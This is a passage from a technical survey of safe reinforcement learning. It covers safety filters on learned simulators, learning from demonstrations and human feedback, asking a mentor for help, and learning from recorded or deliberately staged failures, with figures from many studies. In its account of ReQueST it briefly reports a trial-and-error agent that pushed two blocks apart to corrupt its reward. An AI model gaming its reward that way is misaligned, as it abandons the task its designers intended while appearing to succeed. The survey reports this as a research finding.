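In the vase tests, UNISafe stalled when the researchers changed the time between predictions or delayed the camera images. The ensemble kept flagging states as unfamiliar, probably because contact between an arm and objects varies so much. Under ordinary conditions, the error-based filter had the fewest failures. The researchers point out that an unfinished task does less damage than a broken vase. That is true for an arm on a table, but a car that stalls on a highway creates a new hazard.

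An unfamiliar state may be harmless. If nobody has driven the delivery robot through snow, the models in an ensemble may well disagree about how it will handle a flat path with a light dusting. A robot trained from a fixed log gets no new data to show that the snow is harmless, so it will keep avoiding the path.

Filters also refuse safe actions when the simulator's encoding of a scene omits relevant details, a problem unrelated to unfamiliarity. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studied a ball rolling through a simulated maze with one movable block. The data came from random actions and included many collisions, but the encoding left out the block. Two scenes that differed only in the block's position had practically the same encoding, so a filter that relied on it had to accept an action in both scenes or refuse it in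 both.

They measured this by grouping similar codes and actions and calculating the share of safe actions that were in a group with a dangerous one, which they call the overlap. If a group contains 99 safe actions and one that causes a collision, a filter that makes one decision per group has to refuse all 100 to prevent the collision. They then built a more flexible filter on each kind of code and set it to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

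| Code the filter reads | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block collisions accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The simulator's, trained partly on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate code, trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

With the separate code, the ball reached as many goals as with no filter, and far fewer runs ended in a collision. The other two filters stopped the ball before most goals and accepted more than a tenth of the block collisions. These filters met the 2% limit because most collisions involved the walls, which they could avoid without detecting the block. Mootz and colleagues tested one maze and one simulator, so the percentages may not carry over to other tasks. The separate code also learned from labeled collisions, which an agent under a hard constraint would not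 have.

An agent can become less cautious if it keeps collecting data. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a filter inside the simulator, let a policy act in the real environment while the filter restricts its actions, and use the new recordings to improve the simulator. The region where the ensemble agrees then grows, so the next filter can be less restrictive. This resembles the expansion of a safe set, but it relies on low disagreement instead of a Lipschitz bound and does not prove safety.

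Inside the simulator, the filter receives a reward of 1 for every step it keeps the agent safe and in the familiar region. Leaving the region ends the run with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), the same as for a real failure. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is 100 for staying inside forever and −100 for leaving at once, whether the agent has hit a wall or only reached a state it has no data on.

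The method, called Dyna-SAuR, reduced failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods. On a task in which a cart had to carry a balanced pole to a distant goal, it failed at most once per training run, and the familiar region grew from the starting data to the goal. On a walking robot with 17 state variables, the region grew less and performance leveled off, which Eisele and colleagues regard as a limitation of the method in complex environments. The method also needs initial data, and the failure counts exclude any failures that occurred while collecting it.

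### When the agent is already in danger

All these methods work best when the agent can stay in familiar states. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbance pushes it out. If a gust of wind pushes it out, every available action may be unfamiliar. The fallback action is still the one with the highest V, but that may be the least unfamiliar action rather than the least harmful one.

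MOReL's hard threshold between known and unknown gives the agent even less information for choosing between unfamiliar actions. The car that can no longer avoid the truck 40 meters ahead would hit it at about 52 km/h if it braked as hard as it could, and at 100 km/h if it didn't brake. An agent with no recordings of such emergencies would probably classify both actions as unknown. Both would then lead to HALT with the same penalty, so the agent would have no reason to brake.

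The same problem affects a simulator that developers use to train other agents for emergencies. Suppose they want to teach a driving policy to recover from skids, but the simulator was trained on careful driving. If simulated runs end at the edge of the familiar region, the policy never practices a skid. If the runs continue with a penalty for unfamiliar states, the policy practices on predictions that aren't based on any recorded skids, and the penalty may teach it to favor states where the ensemble's predictions agree.

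An uncertainty score is more useful for testing a finished policy. Developers can set aside the runs with high uncertainty, so a skid that ends well only in the simulator doesn't count as a success. But they still need data or knowledge from somewhere else to find out whether the policy can handle a skid.

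## Learning from safe demonstrations and human guidance

People are one source of such knowledge, because they often know where a danger is before the agent has encountered it. They can do the task while the agent records, or supervise the agent while it learns. But careful people avoid danger too, so their recordings may lack examples of it, just as the agent's own do.

### Matching a teacher without deliberate exploration

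Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a demonstration could replace exploration. The leading algorithms of the time were designed to send the agent wherever its model was poor, which could crash a helicopter. Abbeel and Ng's first helicopter crash happened when a human pilot, exploring the limits of flight by hand, moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges and the strain broke up the rotor head in mid-air.

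Their algorithm has four steps:

1. A teacher performs the task many times while the agent records the states and actions.
2. The agent fits a simulator to all the recordings so far.
3. It finds a policy that is close to the best possible inside the simulator.
4. It tries this policy on the real system. If the policy does about as well as the teacher, the agent stops. Otherwise it adds the new recordings to the data and returns to step 2.

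The agent always does what currently looks best and never acts just to gather information. Let U(π) be the average total reward of policy π in one trial, and let π_T be the teacher's policy. Abbeel and Ng prove that for any tolerance α and any failure probability δ, the algorithm ends with a policy π that satisfies

U(π) ≥ U(π_T) − α

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of rounds grows only polynomially with 1/α, 1/δ, the length of a trial, the largest reward and the size of the problem.

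The theorem requires enough demonstrations and enough test trials of each policy. The agent must know the reward, and each trial must start afresh and last a fixed number of steps. The environment must either have a finite number of states and actions, or have a next state that is a linear function of the action and of known features of the current state, plus random noise.

The proof depends on a result called the Simulation Lemma. Suppose the simulator's probabilities are off by at most ε for some set of state-action pairs, and a policy stays within that set for a whole trial with probability at least 1 − η. The policy's value in the simulator then differs from its real value by at most

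H²εR + ηHR

where H is the number of steps in a trial and R is the largest reward for one step. With H = 10, R = 1, ε = 0.001 and η = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.2, however wrong the simulator is everywhere else. A simulator that is accurate where the teacher goes can therefore evaluate the teacher correctly.

In the simulator, the policy from step 3 performs about as well as the teacher's or better. If it does clearly worse in reality, it must have reached a situation that the simulator models inaccurately, and the recording of that trial helps correct the error. This can happen only a limited number of times before the simulator is accurate enough.

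On the delivery robot's route, the teacher would take the ordinary path. The simulator would still give the shortcut a value of +4, so the robot would try it, fall, and add the fall to its data. The robot would learn about the ledge by falling, even though the algorithm avoids deliberate exploration. Abbeel and Ng argue that policies that try to do well tend to be gentler than exploratory ones, and report that none of the dozens they had flown ever jerked the helicopter around as the pilot had. This argument rests on practical experience, though. The theorem puts no limit on the harm a failed trial can do, and it assumes that another trial will follow.

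For a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per trial and rewards of up to 1, the proof's worst-case bound is about 17 trillion demonstrations to come within 1 unit of the teacher with 95% probability. Real tasks can need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't establish how many.

The teacher doesn't have to be an expert. Abbeel and Ng point out that the recordings only need to make the simulator accurate for at least one good policy, and even bad demonstrations can do this if they pass through the states that policy would visit. The agent can then follow the policy without knowing what happens elsewhere.

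### Why good demonstrators leave the same gap

An agent that strays from its route needs to know how to get back, but skilled people rarely demonstrate this. ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990, is an early example of the problem. Pomerleau describes in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* how it learned to drive in under five minutes by watching a human driver, but a driver who stays in the middle of the lane never shows how to steer back from the edge.

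Pomerleau solved this by shifting and rotating the camera images in software so that the van seemed off-center, then calculating the steering that would bring it back. ALVINN could then learn to recover without anyone letting the van drift toward a ditch. This worked because geometry determines both what the road looks like from a slightly different position and which way to turn. But shifting a picture of a dry road doesn't show how the van would slide on ice.

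Without practice in recovering, an imitator's small mistakes can lead to larger ones, a problem known as compounding error. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake on one step in 1,000 in situations that the demonstrations cover, and that a trip has 1,000 steps. If it always recovers at once, it spends an average of one step per trip off course. If its first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it never finds its way back, the average is 368 steps. In general, the average in this worst case is at most

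εT(T + 1)/2

where ε is now the chance of a mistake per step and T is the number of steps. Doubling the length of a short trip roughly quadruples the time spent off course.

An agent can learn unsafe behavior even from a demonstrator who makes no mistakes. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) collected keyboard-controlled demonstrations of four Safety Gymnasium tasks, all without violations. They trained several kinds of agent on 40 demonstrations per task. The agents also practiced in the environment, where they could observe the reward but not the cost, so they had to infer what was unsafe from what the person avoided.

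Papadopoulos and Vouros's own method, SafeQIL, estimates how likely a state is to belong to the demonstrations and limits the value it assigns to states that probably don't. SAC-GAIL rewards the agent for acting like the demonstrator, and SAC ignores the demonstrations. The table gives the average cost per episode after training.

| Task | Person | SafeQIL | SAC-GAIL | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
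| Reach goals among hazards | 0 | 34 | 45 | 49 |
| Circle within boundaries | 0 | 29 | 34 | 392 |
| Press buttons with a car | 0 | 70 | 98 | 299 |
| Push a box with a car | 0 | 57 | 88 | 245 |

The demonstrations made the agents safer, but still far less safe than the person. SafeQIL also earned less than half the person's reward on the first task and a negative reward on both car tasks. A competing method, VICRL, tries to infer the constraint itself. It did very well on the circling task, where the only hazard is a boundary, with a cost of 5 and slightly more reward than the person. On the first task, where hazards are scattered, its cost was 63, worse than with no demonstrations.

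A demonstration shows where the person went but not why they stayed away from other places, so an unvisited state may be dangerous or just out of the way. SafeQIL treats both kinds as suspect, much as MOReL sends every unknown state to HALT.

### How many demonstrations, and of what kind

More demonstrations don't necessarily help. When Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated two of the tasks with up to eight times as many demonstrations, nearly all the methods generally did worse. They suspect that the demonstrator's habits drifted over several days of recording, so the data paired similar situations with conflicting actions.

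Such variety could make imitation harder and still help train a simulator. Xu and colleagues proved that a simulator need not learn to use the action if the person always does the same thing in the same situation. If a driver brakes early on Monday and late on Tuesday, the recordings show the results of both actions. The best recordings for training a simulator may therefore differ from the best ones to copy.

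Too few demonstrations cause a different kind of failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) studied agents that steer a point around obstacles to a goal. The agent uses recordings to learn a simulator and a safe set, which is roughly the set of states from which earlier runs reached the goal. It then plans with both while continuing to learn.

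On a simple task that required getting around a block, the agent earned no reward with fewer than 125 demonstrations. On a task with a narrow passage, it needed at least 50. In a harder version of the first task, where the agent controlled its acceleration and could not observe its speed, no number of demonstrations that Quessy and colleagues tried was enough.

The cause was a shrinking safe set. An agent with too few demonstrations often failed to reach the goal, and each failure made more states look unsafe. After 50 updates on the simple task, the agent predicted that every move would be unsafe and stayed at the start. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the agent ends up avoiding almost everything.

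Quessy and colleagues' remedy, optimistic forgetting, deletes the last 25 runs from the agent's memory if they scored too poorly. With this method, the agent learned the simple task from as few as 25 demonstrations and the harder version from 125. Because the rule depends only on scores, it could also delete evidence of a real hazard. The risk is small when the obstacle is a block on a screen, but serious if the runs failed because the robot was damaged.

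They also compared three sources of data for the simple task, each supplying 200 recordings. The agent learned fastest at first from recordings of a hand-written controller, which were all much alike. Recordings of an agent that had taught itself a variety of behaviors were more diverse, and learning from them took longer but led to a larger safe set after 50 runs. These results don't show what safe demonstrations can do alone, because half of the 200 recordings contained deliberate collisions with the obstacle.

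### Human feedback on imagined danger

People can recognize that someone is about to fall off a cliff without ever having fallen off one themselves. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used this ability in an experiment at DeepMind, described in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*. Their method, ReQueST, trains a simulator on safe human exploration, and people then judge hypothetical events that the simulator generates. An earlier version had worked only in simple two-dimensional games, with computer-generated feedback instead of real people.

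The task takes place in a simulated arena, which the agent sees from a first-person view. The agent has to eat three apples by moving close to them. Two lie in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. One version of the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. Rahtz and colleagues built this version in three sizes, with the edge closer to the apples in the smaller arenas.

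Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena and produced about 15,000 recordings of up to 15 seconds. They were told to go everywhere, look at things from many angles and vary their movements, but never to fall off. Eating apples was optional, because the aim was to cover the arena. Rahtz and colleagues trained a simulator on these recordings to predict the next images from the agent's actions.

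The simulator then generated 500 short clips of what would follow from random actions. A contractor spent eight hours watching them and drawing a curve for each one. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum as soon as the agent got too close to the edge. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict the height of the curve from the image.

A reward model trained on random clips can be wrong about situations that a planner would seek out. Rahtz and colleagues therefore searched for action sequences that the reward model rated especially high or low, and generated 200 more clips from them. Rating them took another two hours, for a total of 10 person-hours of feedback. If the reward model had wrongly given a high score to something dangerous, this search could expose the mistake before the agent acted on it.

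Finally, the agent went into the real arena, where it planned with the simulator and the reward model. It simulated 128 sequences of 100 actions, carried out the first half of the best one, and then planned again.

Training this agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training one by ordinary trial and error. All the falls during ReQueST's training happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. The trial-and-error agent fell more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned to avoid the edge. But it learned to eat all three apples, while the ReQueST agent ate two on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its runs.

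In a second version of the arena, the distance between two red blocks determined the reward sent to the agent. Touching the blocks counted as unsafe because it corrupted the reward. The trial-and-error agent learned to push them apart for a permanently high reward and barely performed the task. ReQueST got its reward from human judgments instead, and was the only method that could do the task.

The simulator may have learned about falling from the recordings in which contractors fell by mistake. To test this, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained an unsafe state, retrained the simulator, had contractors rate new clips from it, and trained new reward models on those ratings. The resulting agents were not significantly less safe in either version of the arena.

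### Near-danger states and the porcelain cup

ReQueST did not need recorded falls because the contractors had often been close to the edge. Their safe recordings showed the edge from a step away, so the simulator could generate that view. The people rating the clips knew that going further would be bad, and they gave the lowest rating before the agent fell. The penalty would therefore have come first even if the simulator had shown the agent walking on air beyond the edge.

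ReQueST therefore teaches the agent roughly where danger begins, without teaching it much about how harm unfolds. It also depends on danger being visible in the imagined clip. If a simulator shows a crumbling ledge as solid rock, a person who doesn't know the mountain will see a robot crossing it safely and give the clip a good rating.

Rahtz and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The situation is safe while the gripper is closed and unsafe almost as soon as it opens, so there are hardly any intermediate states for a person to demonstrate or a reward model to recognize.

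They suggest two ways around this. The robot could practice with plastic cups, in the hope that the simulator will generalize to porcelain. Or the simulator could learn from plastic cups how things fall, and a person rating the clips could supply the fact that porcelain breaks. Without either, the robot might still be safe because it sticks to what has worked, carrying the cup with the gripper closed. But this fails when the hazard lies on the way to the goal, as the red blocks did.

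There are also tasks that few people can demonstrate safely. Twenty contractors can explore an arena in parallel, but flying a helicopter takes an expert. Rahtz and colleagues add that ordinary exploratory flying wouldn't be enough for aerobatics, because the air behaves differently during the maneuvers. Someone would have to demonstrate those maneuvers specifically.

ReQueST's simulator was also too poor to verify that the finished agent was safe. Long predictions sometimes turned into a jumble of colors, and apples appeared and disappeared. Rahtz and colleagues had hoped that developers could one day check an agent's safety by running it in such a simulator, but theirs didn't stay coherent for a whole episode or match the arena closely enough. They chose the settings for their reward models by testing agents in the actual arena, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real-world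 application. Video generation has improved a great deal since 2022, but the driving simulators that left out most crashes show that a simulator can produce clear images and still misrepresent danger.

### Blocking dangerous actions

A person can also watch the agent explore by itself during training and block unsafe actions, as in a 2017 method by Saunders and colleagues that Rahtz and colleagues cite. If the person never misses an unsafe action, this satisfies a hard constraint.

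Suppose the delivery robot is about to step onto the ledge and its supervisor stops it. The log now contains a label recording that a person judged this action unsafe in this state. It contains no transition for the step, because the robot never took it, so the simulator still predicts a 0.1% chance of a fall. To use the label, the developer has to train something else on it, such as a classifier that predicts which actions the supervisor would block.

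Such a classifier could check actions in place of the supervisor, or mark the places a planner should avoid. But a block doesn't show how bad the outcome would have been. An action that would scratch the robot gets the same label as one that would destroy it, so when every available action does some harm, the labels can't be used to identify the least harmful one. Overcautious labels also tend to persist, because the robot never tries what the supervisor has blocked.

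The supervisor has to act before the agent enters the hazard region, not just before the harm occurs. A car traveling at 100 km/h needs 55 meters to brake to a stop. If the supervisor takes a second to react, the car covers another 28 meters before braking, so the supervisor has to recognize the danger at least 83 meters before the truck. A supervisor who wants a margin for error must intervene even earlier, which blocks more of the agent's attempts near the boundary before their outcomes can be recorded.

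### Asking a mentor

Constant supervision takes a lot of human time, so it would be better if the agent could recognize when it needs help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when this can work. At each step the agent sees its situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

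The paper first shows that, without further restrictions on the mentor's policy, any agent that asks the mentor for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. The mentor's behavior may be too complicated to learn from occasional answers.

The positive result requires the mentor to follow a rule from a known set that is simple enough for ordinary learning methods. One such set contains every rule like "brake if the gap is smaller than some fixed distance." For this set, the proof also requires the gaps to be partly random, because an adversary who could choose each gap exactly could keep causing the agent to make mistakes.

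Under these conditions, an agent with enough time can be almost as safe as the mentor while asking for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero. The guarantee covers the total added risk over the whole run, which makes it much stronger than the usual guarantee about average risk. An agent with an average risk of 0.1% per step has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

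The agent decides when to ask the mentor for help by comparing its situation with earlier ones. It predicts what the mentor would do, then looks for an earlier situation within a distance ε of the current one in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If it finds one, it takes the action itself. Otherwise it asks. It also asks at random from time to time to improve its predictions.

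This is safe only if advice carries over between similar situations, an assumption called local generalization:

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

Here μ(s, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in state s, m(s) is the mentor's action in that state, and L is a constant. If the agent in state s takes the mentor's action for a different state s′, its added risk is at most L times the distance between the two states.

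The agent acts without asking only if the mentor did the same thing within a distance ε, so a wrong prediction adds a risk of at most Lε. This guarantees that R wrong predictions add a total risk of at most LεR. If L is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and the agent mispredicts the mentor 20 times, the total added risk is at most 1%.

Local generalization is closely related to the Lipschitz continuity that safe exploration relies on, and it can fail in the same places. In their later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, which introduced the Heaven or Hell problem, Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical spot on an X-ray for which the risk of cancer rises abruptly above 3 millimeters. If the agent measures similarity by size alone, a spot of 3.1 millimeters looks almost the same as one of 3.0, so the agent may wrongly reuse the mentor's advice. A better description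 of the two cases would place them further apart.

The agent doesn't need to know L, but it needs an accurate measure of how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. The agent could not tell a firm ledge from a crumbling one that looks identical, and neither could the ensembles described earlier.

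### The cost of dimension

The later paper extends the result to agents that also pursue a reward in a world with irreversible changes. Over T steps, both the number of questions and the agent's total shortfall from the mentor grow roughly in proportion to

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of variables that describe a situation. The exponent is always below 1, but with many variables the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls extremely slowly, because the agent needs an answer near every situation it might meet. If it takes 100 answers to cover a line at a given spacing, it takes 10,000 to cover a square and a trillion to cover a space with six dimensions.

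The following table shows what the formula gives if its constant factors are ignored.

| Variables | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 2 | 10% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

For an image of 4,096 numbers, like those in SOOPER's cart task, the share over a million steps would be 99.8%. These are worst-case guarantees, and an agent in a real environment might need far fewer answers if its situations vary in only a few important ways. Plaut and colleagues also expect that recordings made beforehand would considerably reduce the number of questions.

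A mentor can provide examples of recovery that ordinary demonstrations lack, because the agent asks about situations it has reached itself. If the agent drifts toward the edge of the road, the mentor can show it how to steer back, which ALVINN's driver never did. If a gust of wind pushes the car into a skid, the mentor's answer and what follows can be recorded as an example of how to recover. However, the mentor has to answer before the agent acts, and there is little time to ask during a skid.

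The recordings still contain little about what happens after the actions the mentor avoids. Near a hazard, the agent mostly does what the mentor does or would do, so its log again has one kind of action per situation. The algorithms can work without the missing outcomes because they imitate the mentor and never have to predict what a bad action would lead to, but a simulator trained on the same log would have to predict it.

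Plaut and colleagues also want agents to learn caution without a mentor, since one may not always be available. They suggest that an agent might learn from bad but not catastrophic experiences, as a person may become more careful about food after food poisoning. Their model doesn't yet include such experiences.

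## Learning from recorded and deliberate failures

Food poisoning can make a person more careful only if they survive it. Robots can also learn from failures that do little lasting harm, and from failures that happened to others. Developers get recordings of failure in three main ways: they collect records of accidents, such as dashcam videos of crashes; they stage controlled failures with expendable equipment; or they use a low-stakes substitute, such as a slow collision instead of a fast one, or a plastic cup instead of a porcelain one. These recordings let an agent under a hard constraint learn about a hazard without encountering it.

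### Crashing on purpose

Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, built a drone solely to collect crashes, which human demonstrations lack. The drone flew straight in a random direction until it hit something, then returned to its starting point and tried another direction. It crashed about 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments over 40 hours of flight. The crashes cost almost nothing because the drone's protective hull was cheap and easy to replace.

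Gandhi and colleagues did not have a person fly the drone into objects because they expected that human intuition about what to hit would bias the data.

An accelerometer recorded the moment of each impact. A neural network learned to distinguish images from the beginning of a flight, where the drone should continue, from the last images before the impact, where it should not. To steer, the drone also applied the network to the left and right parts of its camera image and turned toward the side that looked safer.

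The table gives the average distance flown before a collision, in meters. The first method steers by estimating distances from the camera image, and the human pilots saw only that image.

| Place | Distance estimates | Crash-trained drone | Human pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass doors | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
| Building entrance | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
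| Short corridors with sharp turns | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |
| Hallway | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| Hallway with chairs | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |

The training data included the office floor and the building entrance, but the drone also flew better than the human pilots in two places it had never seen. Glass caused the distance estimator to overestimate how far away obstacles were, whereas the drone trained on crashes had hit glass before.

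The network evaluates only one action, flying straight ahead, and doesn't predict what happens next, so it isn't a simulator. The recordings would also be a poor basis for a crash simulator. Gandhi and colleagues cut each one off at the impact, and the random flights were all straight, so the data contain little about last-moment swerves.

### Slow collisions

Most robots are too expensive to crash thousands of times at full speed. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, therefore had robots learn mainly from gentle collisions. Their model takes a camera image and a planned sequence of controls, and predicts the probability p of a collision. The planner then adds a collision cost to the cost of the task:

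p · λ · v²

Here v is the robot's speed and λ sets how much collisions matter. The model is an ensemble, and p is a deliberately cautious estimate:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−y)), where y = average score + k · spread

The spread measures how much the ensemble's scores disagree, and k sets the degree of caution. With an average score of −3, p is 4.7% if the models agree exactly. If the spread is 2 and k is 1, p rises to 27%, and the robot has to slow to 42% of its speed to keep the collision penalty the same. It therefore moves slowly through unfamiliar places, learns from any collisions there, and speeds up as the models agree more.

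In simulated tests, Kahn and colleagues replaced the spread with a constant to see whether general caution would work as well. Small constants didn't make the drone safer, and a large one made it fly much too slowly.

The experiments also included a real drone, with a human pilot who intervened whenever a crash was imminent. Each intervention counted as a collision, which was enough because the model predicts only whether a collision will happen.

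Kahn and colleagues let a radio-controlled car crash at full speed. A version that accounted for uncertainty had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 meters per second than one that ignored it, and both avoided collisions in almost 70% of runs after training. The gain is modest and comes from only two repetitions. Kahn and colleagues warn that a robot with overly optimistic uncertainty estimates may still have a catastrophic crash, while one with overly pessimistic estimates will be "perpetually scared."

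Kahn and colleagues assumed that the way the robots moved was at least roughly known. The robots therefore only had to learn from collisions how to recognize obstacles, and the position of a wall doesn't depend on how fast a robot is moving.

### Tracing harm back to its beginning

A recording of a violation can also help an agent recognize the moments before one. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, start with recordings that contain violations, either from supervised demonstrations or from the robot's earlier work on other tasks. Before the robot starts its new task, it learns from them to estimate the risk of each action:

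Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the current state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The equation resembles the one SEE uses to find its feasible zone, but it averages over likely outcomes instead of taking the worst one. If γ is 0.9 and a violation is certain in five steps, Q is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

One policy pursues the task without regard for safety. When it proposes an action whose risk exceeds a threshold, a second policy takes over and tries to reduce the risk. With a threshold of 0.3, the second policy would take over up to 11 steps before a violation that was certain to happen.

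On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL traded off successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method. On a physical surgical research robot that had to avoid obstacles, it was 3 times more efficient. The robot still committed some violations and kept learning from them.

Developers who want to reuse such a robot's log to train a simulator need to check which actions it records. When the recovery policy takes over, the task policy's training data pair the action the task policy proposed with the result of the action the robot actually took. This helps the task policy learn, but a simulator trained on those records could predict that stepping off a ledge leads back to the path.

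*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) combined recorded failures with a learned simulator. Its Latent Safety Filter had to keep a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. UNISafe uses the same approach but adds caution about unfamiliar states.

They recorded 1,300 runs, of which 1,000 used random actions, 150 lifted the bag without a spill and 150 were deliberate candy spills. After training a simulator on all the runs, they labeled the images in which candy had visibly spilled and trained a classifier to recognize these failures. They then trained the filter inside the simulator to find the states from which no action could prevent a spill.

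People therefore only had to label the visible harm. In a simulated task with blocks, the filter flagged the danger at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier flagged a failure at step 28, when they had fallen over.

To test the filter on the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues needed a policy that tended to spill the bag's contents. They trained one on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed on the inside so that nothing could fall out. With an unsealed bag, the policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it. In 3 of those 4, it lost only one piece.

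The sealed bag was a deliberate trick, but it shows how a low-stakes substitute can mislead an agent. Every recording showed a dangerous grip ending well. A robot that practiced with plastic cups could similarly learn that dropping a cup is harmless.

Nakamura and colleagues point out that any safety assurance from the filter holds only relative to its training data. When they trained a simulated car's filter on data with no right turns, it classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

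### Turning successes into failures

Adding failures to the data doesn't ensure that a simulator learns which actions cause them. As described earlier, Xu and colleagues proved that a simulator can fit its data while ignoring the action, unless the data show different actions with different outcomes in the same situation. Their method, CureWM, produces recordings that come close to this:

1. Take a successful action sequence and change it from some point onward, for example by opening the gripper too early. Make mild and severe versions of each change, and leave the earlier actions as they were.
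2. Carry out each altered sequence from the original starting position, in a conventional simulator or on a real robot, and record whether it succeeds.
3. Train the existing learned simulator further on the failures, the altered sequences that still succeeded, and its usual data.

The second step matters because many altered sequences still succeed. In the main experiment, 242 of the 822 added records were failures and 580 were successes. The method does not change the simulator's design or training objective.

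Xu and colleagues tested Cosmos Policy, the model whose predicted values barely distinguished failures from successes. After further training on its official data alone, it still gave 80% of 484 failed test sequences a value above 0.5. In four models trained with CureWM, the share was 30 to 43%. The best of these gave failures an average value of 0.300, compared with 0.602 without CureWM. The average for successes was almost unchanged.

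The test wasn't entirely new to the model, since most of the original demonstrations behind the test sequences were in the official data. Only 53 of the failures came from demonstrations outside that data. On these failures, the share of optimistic predictions fell from 28% to 11%, but all 53 came from just three demonstrations.

The altered training sequences all came from one group of tasks, called Goal. The next table compares the best model with the one trained only on official data. The middle column gives the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so 50% is no better than guessing. A false alarm is a success with a value of 0.5 or less.

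| Task group | Optimistic about failures | Success ranked above failure | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80% → 30% | 50% → 74% | 31% → 38% |
| Spatial | 64% → 48% | 52% → 63% | 36% → 35% |
| Object | 54% → 37% | 47% → 59% | 57% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 48% → 49% | 99.1% → 99.4% |

Some of the improvement carried over to two other groups, but almost none to LIBERO-10. On the Goal tasks, nearly all of it came from weak grips, early releases and tilted wrists, three of the six kinds of change. The model got no better at recognizing failures in which the gripper shook during contact, although its training data included 32 of them. For tilted wrists, it ranked successes and failures better but also wrongly flagged 68% of successes as failures, up from 35%.

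Learning about one kind of failure may not help with another. Xu and colleagues removed one kind of change at a time from the added data, then tested the model on failures of that kind. In one set of test failures, optimism about early releases still fell from 52% to 23%, but optimism about tilted wrists rose from 58% to 70%.

Another test of CureWM used the video simulator Ctrl-World and a physical robot arm that moved a cup. Altering 40 successful demonstrations produced 140 sequences, 107 of which failed when the arm carried them out. One version of the simulator trained on 90 of these failures, 24 altered sequences that succeeded and 31 ordinary successes, while a comparison version trained on only the ordinary successes.

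In two tests with 30 failures in total, an automatic measure classified 27 of the comparison version's predictions as successes, but only 10 of CureWM's. Human raters judged the predictions for the first test's 15 failures and counted 8 successes from the simulator before this training and none from CureWM. CureWM had more recordings to learn from, which may explain part of its advantage, but adding just the 24 altered successes to the comparison data did not reduce the number of optimistic predictions.

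The cup failures didn't help when the same arm picked up cubes. Failures recorded with cubes did lead to somewhat better predictions.

### Why fewer optimistic predictions can mislead

Suppose a simulator gives every action sequence a value of 0.6, whether it will succeed or fail. Subtracting 0.2 from every prediction reduces the share of failures valued above 0.5 from 100% to zero, but the simulator still can't distinguish failures from successes. A planner that picks the highest value would choose as before, and a filter that rejects everything below 0.5 would reject every success. The LIBERO-10 results are close to this case.

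Xu and colleagues therefore also measured the value gap, the average value for successes minus the average for failures. They used it to compare altered sequences with ordinary failures from the robot's own attempts. They ran the policy 8,000 times, and it failed 238 times. They then trained one model on 140 of these failures and another on 140 altered sequences that had failed. Both models had the same number of failures per task, the same added successes and the same length of training.

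| Training data | Optimistic about failures | Average value, failures | Average value, successes | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official data only | 79% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| With ordinary failures | 67% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| With altered sequences | 47% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

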